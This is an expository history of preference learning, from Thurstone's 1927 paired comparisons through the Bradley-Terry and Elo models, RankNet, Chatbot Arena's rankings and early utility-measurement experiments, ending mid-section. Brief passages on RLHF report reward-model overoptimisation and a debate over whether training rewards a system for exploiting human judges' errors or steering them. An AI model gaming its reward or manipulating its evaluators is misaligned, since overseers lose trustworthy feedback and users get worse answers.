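# The history of preference learning, from utility elicitation to learning from human feedback

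## What preference learning is and the concepts it uses

Preference learning means inferring what people want from what they choose, say or do. It produces a set of scores, or a function that computes scores, that a decision maker or a machine can act on. Psychologists have built models of preferences since the 1920s, and economists, market researchers and computer scientists later built their own. Most people now encounter the results in chatbots.

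Suppose that someone tells a chatbot they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two possible replies. One is blunt: practise the slides, get some sleep, stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, proposes a single practice run, and advises the user to pick one or two points for the audience to remember and then rest. A paid reader compares two replies of this kind and clicks on the better one. Developers collect a great many such choices and train the chatbot on them by a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline it has three steps:

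1. Developers take a language model, a program that continues text, and train it further on questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely carrying on from it.
2. They collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model to them. This is a learned function, usually a neural network, that gives any answer a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer.
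3. They have the language model generate answers to new questions, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model takes the place of a written rule for what makes an answer good. It is an imperfect substitute, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective". If developers train a language model against it for too long, the scores can keep rising while people like the answers less, a failure known as overoptimisation. After a language model's initial training, developers now combine RLHF with the instruction training of step 1 and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

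Four questions help in comparing this procedure with its predecessors, some of which are almost a century old:

- What did the researchers ask people to do?
- What model linked the answers to preferences?
- What did anyone use the fitted model for?
- How did errors come to light?

Chatbot developers ask people to choose the better of two answers. They usually model these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. They then use the fitted scores to train the chatbot. Errors are difficult to detect. They show up when people read the trained chatbot's answers and find, for instance, that the answers have grown longer without getting better. Checks on the reward model, which produces the scores, were rarer, at least in the early years. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained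 in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

### Utility as an order and as a scale

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. If someone would most like to spend a free week at the seaside, then in the hills, and lastly at home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 5 and 4. Utility in this sense records only the order of the outcomes, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning.

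Even ranking options requires some consistency. Suppose a person prefers the seaside to the hills, the hills to home, and home to the seaside. A list of pairwise preferences can include this cycle, but a utility function cannot represent it, because the seaside's number would have to be both higher and lower than home's. *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019) treats utility functions, which evaluate each alternative by itself, and pairwise preferences, which compare alternatives two at a time, as separate approaches to representing preferences, and notes that they lead to different kinds of learning.

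Many uses of utility need more than an order. Let the seaside have utility 8, the hills 6 and home 0, and let the gaps now mean something: the step from home to the hills is three times as large as the step from the hills to the seaside. These numbers form an interval scale. Temperature in degrees Celsius is a familiar example, since one can convert it to Fahrenheit without losing anything about the weather. For utility the permitted conversion is

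new utility = a × old utility + b, with a greater than zero.

With a = 5 and b = 20, the numbers for the three weeks become 60, 50 and 20. The conversion changes the unit and the zero but keeps ratios of differences the same, so (50 − 20) / (60 − 50) is 3, as (6 − 0) / (8 − 6) was. Ratios of the numbers themselves do change, since 8 is a third more than 6 but 60 is only a fifth more than 50. It is therefore meaningless to call the seaside "a third better" than the hills.

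The person's ranking of the three weeks is not enough to infer the factor of three. That requires richer evidence, such as choices under risk. Expected utility theory values a lottery at its average utility, so under this theory the person should be indifferent between the hills for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of the seaside and a one-in-four chance of home.

The arbitrary zero has practical consequences for RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which an operator must keep or replace an engine at either low or high mileage. Lowering both actions' scores by about 0.76 at low mileage and raising both by about 0.10 at high mileage doesn't change the model's predictions of which action people prefer at each mileage, because comparisons determine only the difference between the two scores. Similarly, if people only compare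 a chatbot's answers to the same question, their choices don't show whether an answer with a score of 4 to one question is better than an answer with a score of 3 to another.

Interval scales also do not allow comparisons between people. If each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, a 6 for one person and a 6 for another need not stand for equal satisfaction. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices of many readers still has to balance their preferences somehow. Rawat points out that the result depends on whom the developers sampled and on the statistical model they used to combine the answers, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, treats aggregating different people's preferences as a separate subject from learning one person's.

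### A robot in a corridor

Choosing a week's holiday is a single decision, but a robot, a driver or a game player makes a series of decisions, each of which changes what is possible next. The standard mathematical description of this is the Markov decision process, which a very small example can show in full.

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3. The process has four parts:

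- **States.** These are the situations in which the robot can find itself, here the five cells.
- **Actions.** In every cell the robot can try to go left or right.
- **Transition probabilities.** An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. (Going left from cell 1 also leaves it where it is.)
- **Reward function.** Each time step that the robot spends in cells 1 to 4 brings a reward of −1. Reaching cell 5 brings +10 and ends the run.

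"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. They also include a discount factor between 0 and 1, written here as γ. A reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step of delay.

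A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as "cell 3, right, cell 4, right, cell 5". A short piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with discounting:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Without discounting (γ = 1), the direct trajectory has a return of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. With γ = 0.9, its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If the robot first goes left to cell 2 and then turns round, it passes through cells 3, 2, 3 and 4 before reaching the charger. This detour has an undiscounted return of 6. With γ = 0.9, its return is about 3.1, because the detour adds two rewards of −1 and delays the 10.

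A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Always go right" and "go right with probability 0.8, otherwise left" are both policies. Because the wheels sometimes slip, one policy can produce many trajectories, so it is natural to measure a policy by its average return. Starting from cell 3, "always go right" has an average return of about 7.8 without discounting, slightly less than the 8 of a run with no slips. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with a high average return.

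In such a process, the return of a whole trajectory corresponds to the utility of a holiday. Adding a constant to every trajectory's return leaves the preferences between trajectories unchanged, but adding a constant to the reward for each step can change them. If we add 2 to every reward in the corridor, each step in cells 1 to 4 earns +1 and the charger earns +12. Without discounting, the robot then gains from every step of delay and does best never to reach the charger. Designers can easily make this kind of error when they write rewards by hand, which is one reason for wanting to learn rewards from people.

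### Questions, behaviour and judgments

The designer has to come up with the −1 and the 10, which are supposed to express what the robot's owner cares about. The designer can find this out in three quite different ways.

One way to learn the owner's preferences is to ask her. For example, she could be asked how many steps in the corridor she would accept before a charged robot was no longer worth the wait. If leaving the robot switched off counts as 0, an owner with the rewards above would answer ten. Economists and psychologists call this kind of questioning elicitation. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that researchers cannot normally observe preferences directly. It also mentions a standard type of question about time, in which people choose between taking something now and waiting for something else. The designer of the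 questions controls which trade-offs they cover, but the answers concern imagined situations, and what people say about those may differ from what they would do.

The designer could instead give the owner a remote control and record how she drives the robot. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two professional versions of this task, in which a marketing analyst has a log of customers' purchases and redeemed coupons, and an engineer has recordings of expert helicopter pilots or drivers. Both want to find the reward function behind the recorded decisions. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to rewards. The corridor example shows why it is hard. The owner drives right from every cell, as she should if the charger is worth 10, but she would do the same if it were worth 100, because she faces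 no trade-off in which the difference would change her choice.

Inference from behaviour also needs an assumption about how well people pursue their own ends. Rawat and Rust say the usual assumption is that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. They question this because the chess program AlphaZero can beat any human player, so even the best players evidently fall short of optimal play. A method that treats every move as the best available will therefore lead to some wrong inferences. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

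The remaining way, used in RLHF, is to let the robot move and ask the owner to judge what it did. She watches recordings of the direct trajectory and the detour and says which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) lists several advantages over demonstrations. People can judge a task they can't perform well enough to demonstrate, and a learner that relies on demonstrations struggles to surpass the demonstrator. People also often demonstrate behavior that differs from what they would want from a machine. Finally, a learner that asks for judgments can choose what to ask about next, which it can't do with a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

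These advantages come with a hazard that recordings of the owner's own driving do not have, because the machine being judged is also rewarded for favourable judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues report a debate over whether such training may reward a system for exploiting errors in human judgment, or for steering its judges towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. They also note that designers can combine the two sources, using judgments to refine what a system first learned from demonstrations.

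Whether learning from judgments counts as a form of inverse reinforcement learning depends partly on what one emphasises. Lambert and colleagues call the two highly related, since both produce a learned reward function. Rawat separates them by purpose, because inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain observed behaviour, while RLHF builds a reward from judgments and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. This difference affects what counts as an error, since a reward that is substantially wrong about what the person wanted fails as an explanation but can still produce a useful policy.

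### The fields involved

Four research communities developed these methods for different purposes. Psychologists wanted to measure judgments and attitudes that have no physical unit. Economists wanted to explain choices and predict how they would change, and the neighbouring field of decision analysis used utilities to advise people facing hard decisions. Marketing researchers wanted to know which product buyers would choose before a company made it. Artificial intelligence researchers wanted machines to act as their users would want. Rawat describes economics as an "inference culture", which aims to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which aims to act in it.

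The communities often worked without citing one another, and their vocabularies drifted apart. An economist's utility is close to a reinforcement learning researcher's reward, and control engineers work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A "policy" is a tax or a regulation in economics and a decision rule in reinforcement learning. The name "preference learning" came late. In 2019, *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* still described preference learning as a recent addition to the tasks of machine learning, decades after psychologists had begun fitting scores to comparisons.

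Several observations suggest that the fields neglected each other's work, though no citation count backs this claim. Lambert and colleagues found little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the literature on RLHF. They attribute this to the engineering path that led to a workable method. Even within artificial intelligence, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The closest parallel is between economics and machine learning. Rawat and Rust trace how economists in the 1980s, and machine learning researchers more than a decade later, tried to infer rewards from sequences of choices and arrived at nearly the same formula for the probability of each action. They add that Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues rediscovered the economists' approach as late as 2024, when they derived the formula from a random utility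 model, in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part.

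## Thurstone's scale of crimes and the Bradley–Terry and Elo models

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Louis Thurstone tried to measure how serious people think different crimes are. Psychologists already had methods for studying how well people tell two weights apart, but in those experiments they knew the true weights. Nobody had an independent measure of the seriousness of arson or libel, so Thurstone had to estimate it from people's judgments alone.

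Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences in pairs. Every offence appeared once with every other, making 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to choose one even if they were guessing. Some students in a trial run had not known all the legal terms, so he handed out a sheet of definitions. At most five students left any given pair blank.

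The answers gave him a proportion for each pair. For instance, 75.4 per cent of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging. Thurstone treated such proportions as evidence of how far apart two crimes were in seriousness. If 90 per cent of judges say crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent say B is worse than C, then A must be further from B than B is from C. To work out how much further, he needed a theory of why people's answers vary.

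He assumed that a person's impression of an offence fluctuates. Forgery seems a little worse than usual on some occasions and a little less bad on others, and these impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around an average. A person who compares two offences is really comparing two momentary impressions, and underlines whichever happens to be higher. The difference between two independent normal impressions is also normal, and its average is the distance between the two offences on the scale. The probability that someone judges offence k worse than offence a is therefore

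P(k over a) = Φ( (Sₖ − Sₐ) / √(σₖ² + σₐ²) )

Here S is the average seriousness of an offence, σ is the standard deviation of people's impressions of it, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Thurstone ran this formula backwards to get scale values. A proportion of 90 per cent corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations and one of 55 per cent to 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C. He began by assuming that the differences have the same spread for every pair, and used that spread as his unit. He then averaged each offence's distances from all the others to get its position, and set vagrancy, the least serious offence, at zero. All four sex offences on the list ranked as more serious than every property offence.

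Thurstone then went back and estimated a separate σ for each offence, which allowed him to check the formula against the original answers. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a σ of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. So

(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94

and Φ(0.94) is 0.83. The formula predicts that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. Other pairs fitted less well, with errors of 6 or 7 percentage points and occasionally 8 or 9. This is a check of internal consistency only, since Thurstone used the same 171 proportions to estimate the scale and to test it.

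Thurstone's scale ranked rape as the most serious offence and homicide second, but 56 per cent of the students chose homicide when they compared the two directly. Rape ranked higher because of the comparisons with the other 17 offences. Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might explain the discrepancy. Chance is a possible explanation but not an overwhelming one, since a sample of 266 would differ from 50 per cent by 6 points or more about one time in twenty if opinion were evenly divided. People may also weigh homicide against rape on grounds that play no part when they compare either with smuggling, which a single scale cannot represent.

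### One wavering judge or many who disagree

Thurstone's theory describes one person making the same comparison hundreds of times, but his data came from 266 students who each made it once. He called this "a weak point in the argument". It matters because the formula turns a 55–45 split into the same small distance whether every student was wavering or 55 per cent were certain of one answer and 45 per cent were certain of the other.

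A companion paper, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, set out the theory in general form:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The term x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in a single comparison. For example, a judge in a generous mood might rate two handwriting samples both higher than usual, which makes r positive. Thurstone distinguished five cases with increasingly strong simplifications. In the last, Case V, he assumed that r is zero and all the σ are equal.

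With one judge, Thurstone could define the scale as whatever spacing makes the impressions of each item normally distributed, but with a group he also had to assume that people's differing opinions are normally distributed. He thought this was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the items.

Thurstone soon tried a group that probably was split. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he asked 239 undergraduates of deliberately mixed backgrounds which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs from a list of 21. The Case V formula reproduced the proportions with an average error of 3 percentage points. Part of that error was noise in the answers, since the proportions moved by almost 2 points when he repeated some pairs on the same form. The worst fit, with an average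 error of 6 points, was for preferences about Jews. Thurstone pointed out that 15 per cent of the students were Jewish and that prejudice was common among the others, so the distribution of attitudes might have had two peaks.

Thurstone was pleased with the result, and the scale describes the group's votes impressively well. But a close fit is only weak evidence of what individuals prefer, because the scale can predict how a divided group will vote even if no member has the preferences it describes.

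### From odds to the Bradley–Terry formula

The area under a normal curve has no simple formula, so Thurstone had to look up his numbers in printed tables. A different assumption leads to a formula that anyone can work out by hand. Suppose that odds multiply. If A wins against B at odds of 2 to 1, and B wins against C at 3 to 1, then A should win against C at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each item can have a score s such that

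ln( p / (1 − p) ) = s_A − s_B

where p is the probability that A wins. Solving for p gives the Bradley–Terry model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

An equivalent version uses positive strengths, π = e^s, so the probability that A beats B is p = π_A / (π_A + π_B). Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C fit the example. A beats B with probability 6/9, B beats C with probability 3/4, and A beats C with probability 6/7.

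Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the argument from odds to I. J. Good in 1955 and collect more than twenty alternatives. One of them stays within Thurstone's theory. Suppose that each momentary impression comes from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it will be approximately normal, and Thurstone's original model follows. If it is the strongest of them, it will often follow a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then the probability of choosing A is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The two models therefore differ only in their assumption about noise. (Economists build their random utility models in the same way.)

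In practice it is hard to tell them apart. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, compared the two curves on the scale that chess players use, where a difference of 200 points is one class of playing strength. These are the expected scores of the stronger player:

| Rating difference | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.638 | 0.640 |
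| 200 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 300 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| 400 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| 600 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

The normal and logistic curves differ most in very uneven contests. At a rating difference of 600 points, the normal curve gives odds of about 58 to 1 favoring the stronger player and the logistic curve about 31 to 1, so upsets are nearly twice as common under the logistic. Elo proposed long matches between players one, two and three classes apart to test which curve fits better, but he knew of no such test.

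### Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the formula for chess by 1929. He wanted to rank players in tournaments where counting wins would be unfair because some pairs had met more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that Zermelo asserted the model without deriving it, then looked for the player strengths that made the results most probable. This method, now called maximum likelihood estimation, was then very new. Zermelo worked out a step-by-step procedure for finding the strengths and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924.

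He also found that the method fails if one group of players wins every game against the rest. No finite strengths fit best in that case, because raising the group's strengths always makes the results more probable. Thurstone had the same problem, since a unanimous vote corresponds to an infinite distance, and in 1928 he discarded all proportions above 97 or below 3 per cent. Both methods estimate distances from inconsistencies in the answers, so perfectly consistent answers show only the order of the items.

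Few people noticed Zermelo's paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, in work on comparing experimental treatments. Glickman suspects that neither they nor Elo knew of Zermelo's paper, since none of them cited it. The earliest mention he found in the literature on paired comparisons is by Good in 1955. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, say that statisticians in general became aware of the paper only in the mid-1960s.

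In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the model from pairs to choices among any number of options. His choice axiom implies that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what the other options are. If someone is twice as likely to choose tea as coffee, that ratio must stay the same when juice is added. Each option therefore has a strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

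The axiom handles similar options poorly. Suppose someone is equally likely to spend a free week at the seaside or in the hills, and is then offered a second seaside resort, practically identical to the first. The axiom now requires each of the three options to have a probability of one third, so the chance of a week in the hills falls from a half to a third. But the new resort gives the person no reason to like the hills less, so one would expect the hills to keep their half and the two resorts to share the other.

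The problem remains when people are asked only about pairs. Suppose the second resort is identical to the first except for a free breakfast. The breakfast matters little when the alternative is the hills, so perhaps 50 per cent would choose the first resort over the hills and 53 per cent would choose the second. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that only 53 per cent would choose the second resort over the first, but in reality almost everyone would take the breakfast. Thurstone's general law can accommodate this through r. If each σ is 1 and the resorts' scores differ by 0.1, a correlation of 0.999 between impressions of the two resorts gives about 99 per cent for the one with breakfast, while a correlation of zero with the hills still gives 53 per cent for the second resort over the hills. But Thurstone saw that with a separate r for every pair, there are always more unknowns than observed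 proportions.

### Elo's ratings as a running fit

Zermelo's method uses all the games at once, but chess federations wanted to revise ratings after each event, and for years they did so by hand. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired a rating committee of the United States Chess Federation from 1959, designed a system for making these revisions. The US federation has used it since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970.

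A player rated 1700 who meets one rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.76, with a draw counting as half a win. After the game,

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K controls how much recent games count. The American federation used K = 32, while the world federation used 10 for its more settled masters. With K = 32, a win raises the 1700 player's rating by 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 8 points. A draw lowers it by about 8 points and a loss by about 24.

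Elo presented the rule as a way of averaging a player's latest results into the earlier ones. It is also a step towards the maximum of the likelihood that Zermelo used. Let y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability of a win. The logarithm of the probability of the actual result is

L = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

When a player's score s rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Therefore

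dL/ds = y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p

This is the actual result minus the expected one. Moving the player's score a little in the direction that increases L gives Elo's rule, with K as the size of the step. K can also absorb the constant that converts s to chess points. The match is exact for the logistic curve. Elo originally took his expected scores from the normal curve, for which the slope of L includes another factor, but both federations switched to the logistic formula when they computerised their ratings.

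Fitting a Bradley–Terry model and updating Elo ratings are thus two ways of optimizing the same objective. A full fit goes over all the results repeatedly until the scores converge. Elo's method uses each result once, in the order of play, and gradually reduces the influence of older results, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

### Scores from a neural network

In all these methods each item has its own score, so a new offence or a new player has none until someone has made some comparisons. One way round this is to compute the score from a description of the item. Christopher Burges and colleagues at Microsoft did so for web search in 2005, with a system called RankNet, in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. A neural network f took numerical features of a search query and a web page and returned a single number. For a pair in which page A should rank above page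 B, the quantity to minimise was

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B))) )

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, with f(A) and f(B) in place of the two separate scores. If the network scores both pages equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores B higher by 2, the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss contains the same error term as Elo's rule, but training adjusts the network's weights, which all pages share, instead of two individual scores. One comparison can therefore change the scores of pages that were not part of it, and the trained network can score pages that nobody has judged.

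Burges and colleagues derived their pairs from relevance grades that judges had given to pages, rather than asking people to compare pages. Otherwise, their method already had the components of a chatbot's reward model: a neural network that outputs one number, pairs of items, and the pairwise logistic loss. Later researchers replaced the search features with the text of an answer or a trajectory of behaviour.

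### Ranking chatbots by public vote

In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) also applied the formula much as it was originally used in chess, publishing a ranking of language models with Elo ratings. On the site, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

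Elo's method suited this task poorly because its ratings depend on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports a demonstration in which replaying the same votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Some dependence on order is desirable for chess players, whose skill can change, but a language model with fixed weights does not get better or worse between votes. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, first tried averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings. In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, it switched to a full Bradley–Terry fit, as its *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) explains. The order of votes no longer mattered, and a tie counted as half a win and half a loss. The ranking barely changed. The main improvement was to the margins of error, which had been too wide and now varied properly with the number of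 votes for each model.

The new method assumes that models stay the same, so LMSYS stopped combining different versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version then scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that means voters should prefer the older version about 57 per cent of the time. Voters may really have preferred it, but LMSYS also considered that visitors might have changed their questions or voting habits after July, when the older version had left the site, and that the older version had never faced the newest competitors. LMSYS therefore brought it back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

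*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a more serious criticism. It analysed 2 million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Publishing only the best result inflates the rating. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will, on average, be about 15 points too high by chance.

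Singh and colleagues also found very unequal access to the data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received less than a third. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The organisers had also quietly retired 205 models, though their official list of retired models contained only 47. Retirements can undermine a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses shared opponents to compare models that never met. If the questions change in the meantime, those indirect comparisons mix results from different conditions, as LMSYS had suspected with GPT-4. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

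In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers, by then called LMArena, said several of the critics' claims were incorrect and argued that selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. They also promised to state openly that every provider may test multiple versions, and to mark retired models. When more than ten models had been in testing at once, they would label a released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, they had stressed that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this missed the point, because companies could still pick the winner from dozens of candidates.

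Each side is right about a different effect. Fresh votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove the advantage a company gains by trying many styles of answer and releasing the one that visitors like best, since that version really does win more votes. Whether this is a fault depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure.

The site has since grown. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million users a month. The argument about what its votes mean has continued. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well models perform long tasks with real consequences. It relies heavily on Singh and colleagues, whose evidence about private testing and unequal data makes overfitting to the site plausible but does not measure persuasion.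 Surge AI offers more direct evidence. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, in some cases because voters had chosen a confident but false answer. However, it sells human judgments of this kind, so it has an interest in finding the public's votes unreliable. A better statistical fit would not settle the argument, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates which answers people choose and has no term for whether they chose well.

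## Measuring utility with gambles, from Mosteller and Nogee to Keeney

Thurstone inferred the distance between two crimes from how often people disagreed about which was worse, so when everyone agreed, he could infer only the order. In the 1940s economists took up a way of measuring distances from the risks a person is willing to take, which works even for someone whose answers never vary.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They stated a set of conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles. They then proved that for anyone who meets these conditions, one can give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected (that is, average) utility. Modern textbooks usually give four axioms:

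- The person can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided that the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability.

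The third axiom makes measurement possible. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, gives the example of a person who is indifferent between 600 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of 500 dollars and a 0.6 chance of 1,000. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so let 500 dollars have utility 0 and 1,000 dollars utility 1. Then

u(600) = 0.4 × u(500) + 0.6 × u(1,000) = 0.6

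The sum of 600 dollars is a fifth of the way from 500 to 1,000 dollars, but six tenths of the way in utility. The gamble pays 800 dollars on average, so this person would give up 200 dollars of average winnings to avoid the risk. Economists call this risk aversion. In a standard gamble, the questioner varies the probability until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount.

The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1948 that such measurements can also count against the theory. Suppose the same person is indifferent between 1,000 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of 10,000 dollars and a 0.8 chance of 500. The utility of 10,000 dollars is then 1/0.2 = 5. A gamble with a 0.12 chance of 10,000 dollars, and 500 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so the person should be indifferent between that gamble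 and 600 dollars. Someone who clearly prefers one of them is not maximising expected utility.

### Poker dice at Harvard

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war and discussed his plans with them by letter. *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports the experiment that he and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran from February to May 1949. They recruited ten Harvard students and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, and gave each a dollar to play with at the start of every session.

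The experimenters showed a hand of poker dice, such as a pair of sixes, and named a prize. A player could refuse the bet and neither win nor lose money. If he accepted, he rolled five dice. He won the prize if he beat the hand and lost five cents if he didn't. The players knew the odds for every hand.

Let p be the probability of winning and M the prize. Give the refusal utility 0 and the loss of five cents utility −1. A player who is indifferent between refusing and accepting must satisfy

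0 = p × u(M) + (1 − p) × (−1)

and therefore

u(M) = (1 − p) / p

With a one-in-six chance of winning, for instance, the prize that makes the player indifferent has a utility of (5/6) / (1/6) = 5. The experimenters used seven hands, which gave seven points on each player's utility curve. The last column shows the prize at which someone who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent.

| Chance of winning | Utility of the prize at indifference | Prize that makes the bet fair |
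|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 0.5 | 2.5 cents |
| 49.8% | 1 | 5 cents |
| 33.2% | 2 | 10 cents |
| 16.7% | 5 | 25 cents |
| 9.0% | 10 | 51 cents |
| 4.7% | 20 | $1.01 |
| 1.0% | 101 | $5.07 |

A player who would not take the one-in-six bet for less than 35 cents was therefore risk-averse, because 35 cents gave him only as much utility as 25 cents gives a risk-neutral player.

In practice, the same player might accept a bet on one occasion and refuse it on another. The axioms do not allow this, but Thurstone's work on fluctuating judgments had led psychologists to expect it. Mosteller and Nogee defined a player as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time. They kept the hand fixed and varied the prize, because most people are more familiar with amounts of money than with probabilities.

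One student behaved too erratically for any curve to fit. The other students tended to have concave curves, which flatten as the prize grows and imply risk aversion. The guardsmen tended to have convex curves, which steepen as the prize grows and imply a taste for risk. The experimenters used the curves to predict whether each player would accept more complicated bets, which involved two hands at once and a separate prize for beating both. These predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

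### A die with nonsense syllables

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to improve on this at Stanford in 1954. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), they objected that the Harvard report had not stated its predictions precisely enough for anyone to judge how well they had held up, and that the experiment had not systematically used further choices to check whether its numbers formed an interval scale.

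Another objection drew on psychologists' finding that bettors tend to overvalue small probabilities and undervalue large ones. If the player who wants 35 cents for a one-in-six bet takes the odds at face value, the utility of 35 cents is 5. But he may instead value money in exact proportion to its amount, so that 35 cents has utility 7, and feel that his chance of winning is only one in eight. The formula then gives (7/8) / (1/8) = 7, which fits his behaviour equally well, so his choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

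Davidson and his colleagues therefore needed an event that people would treat as having a probability of one half. They could not use a coin, because students in a pilot study often preferred betting on heads to betting on tails. Instead they used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Students did not mind which syllable won and which lost, so they evidently thought the two equally likely.

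With even chances the probabilities drop out of the calculation. A person who is indifferent between a gamble on x or y and a gamble on z or w must have

u(x) + u(y) = u(z) + u(w)

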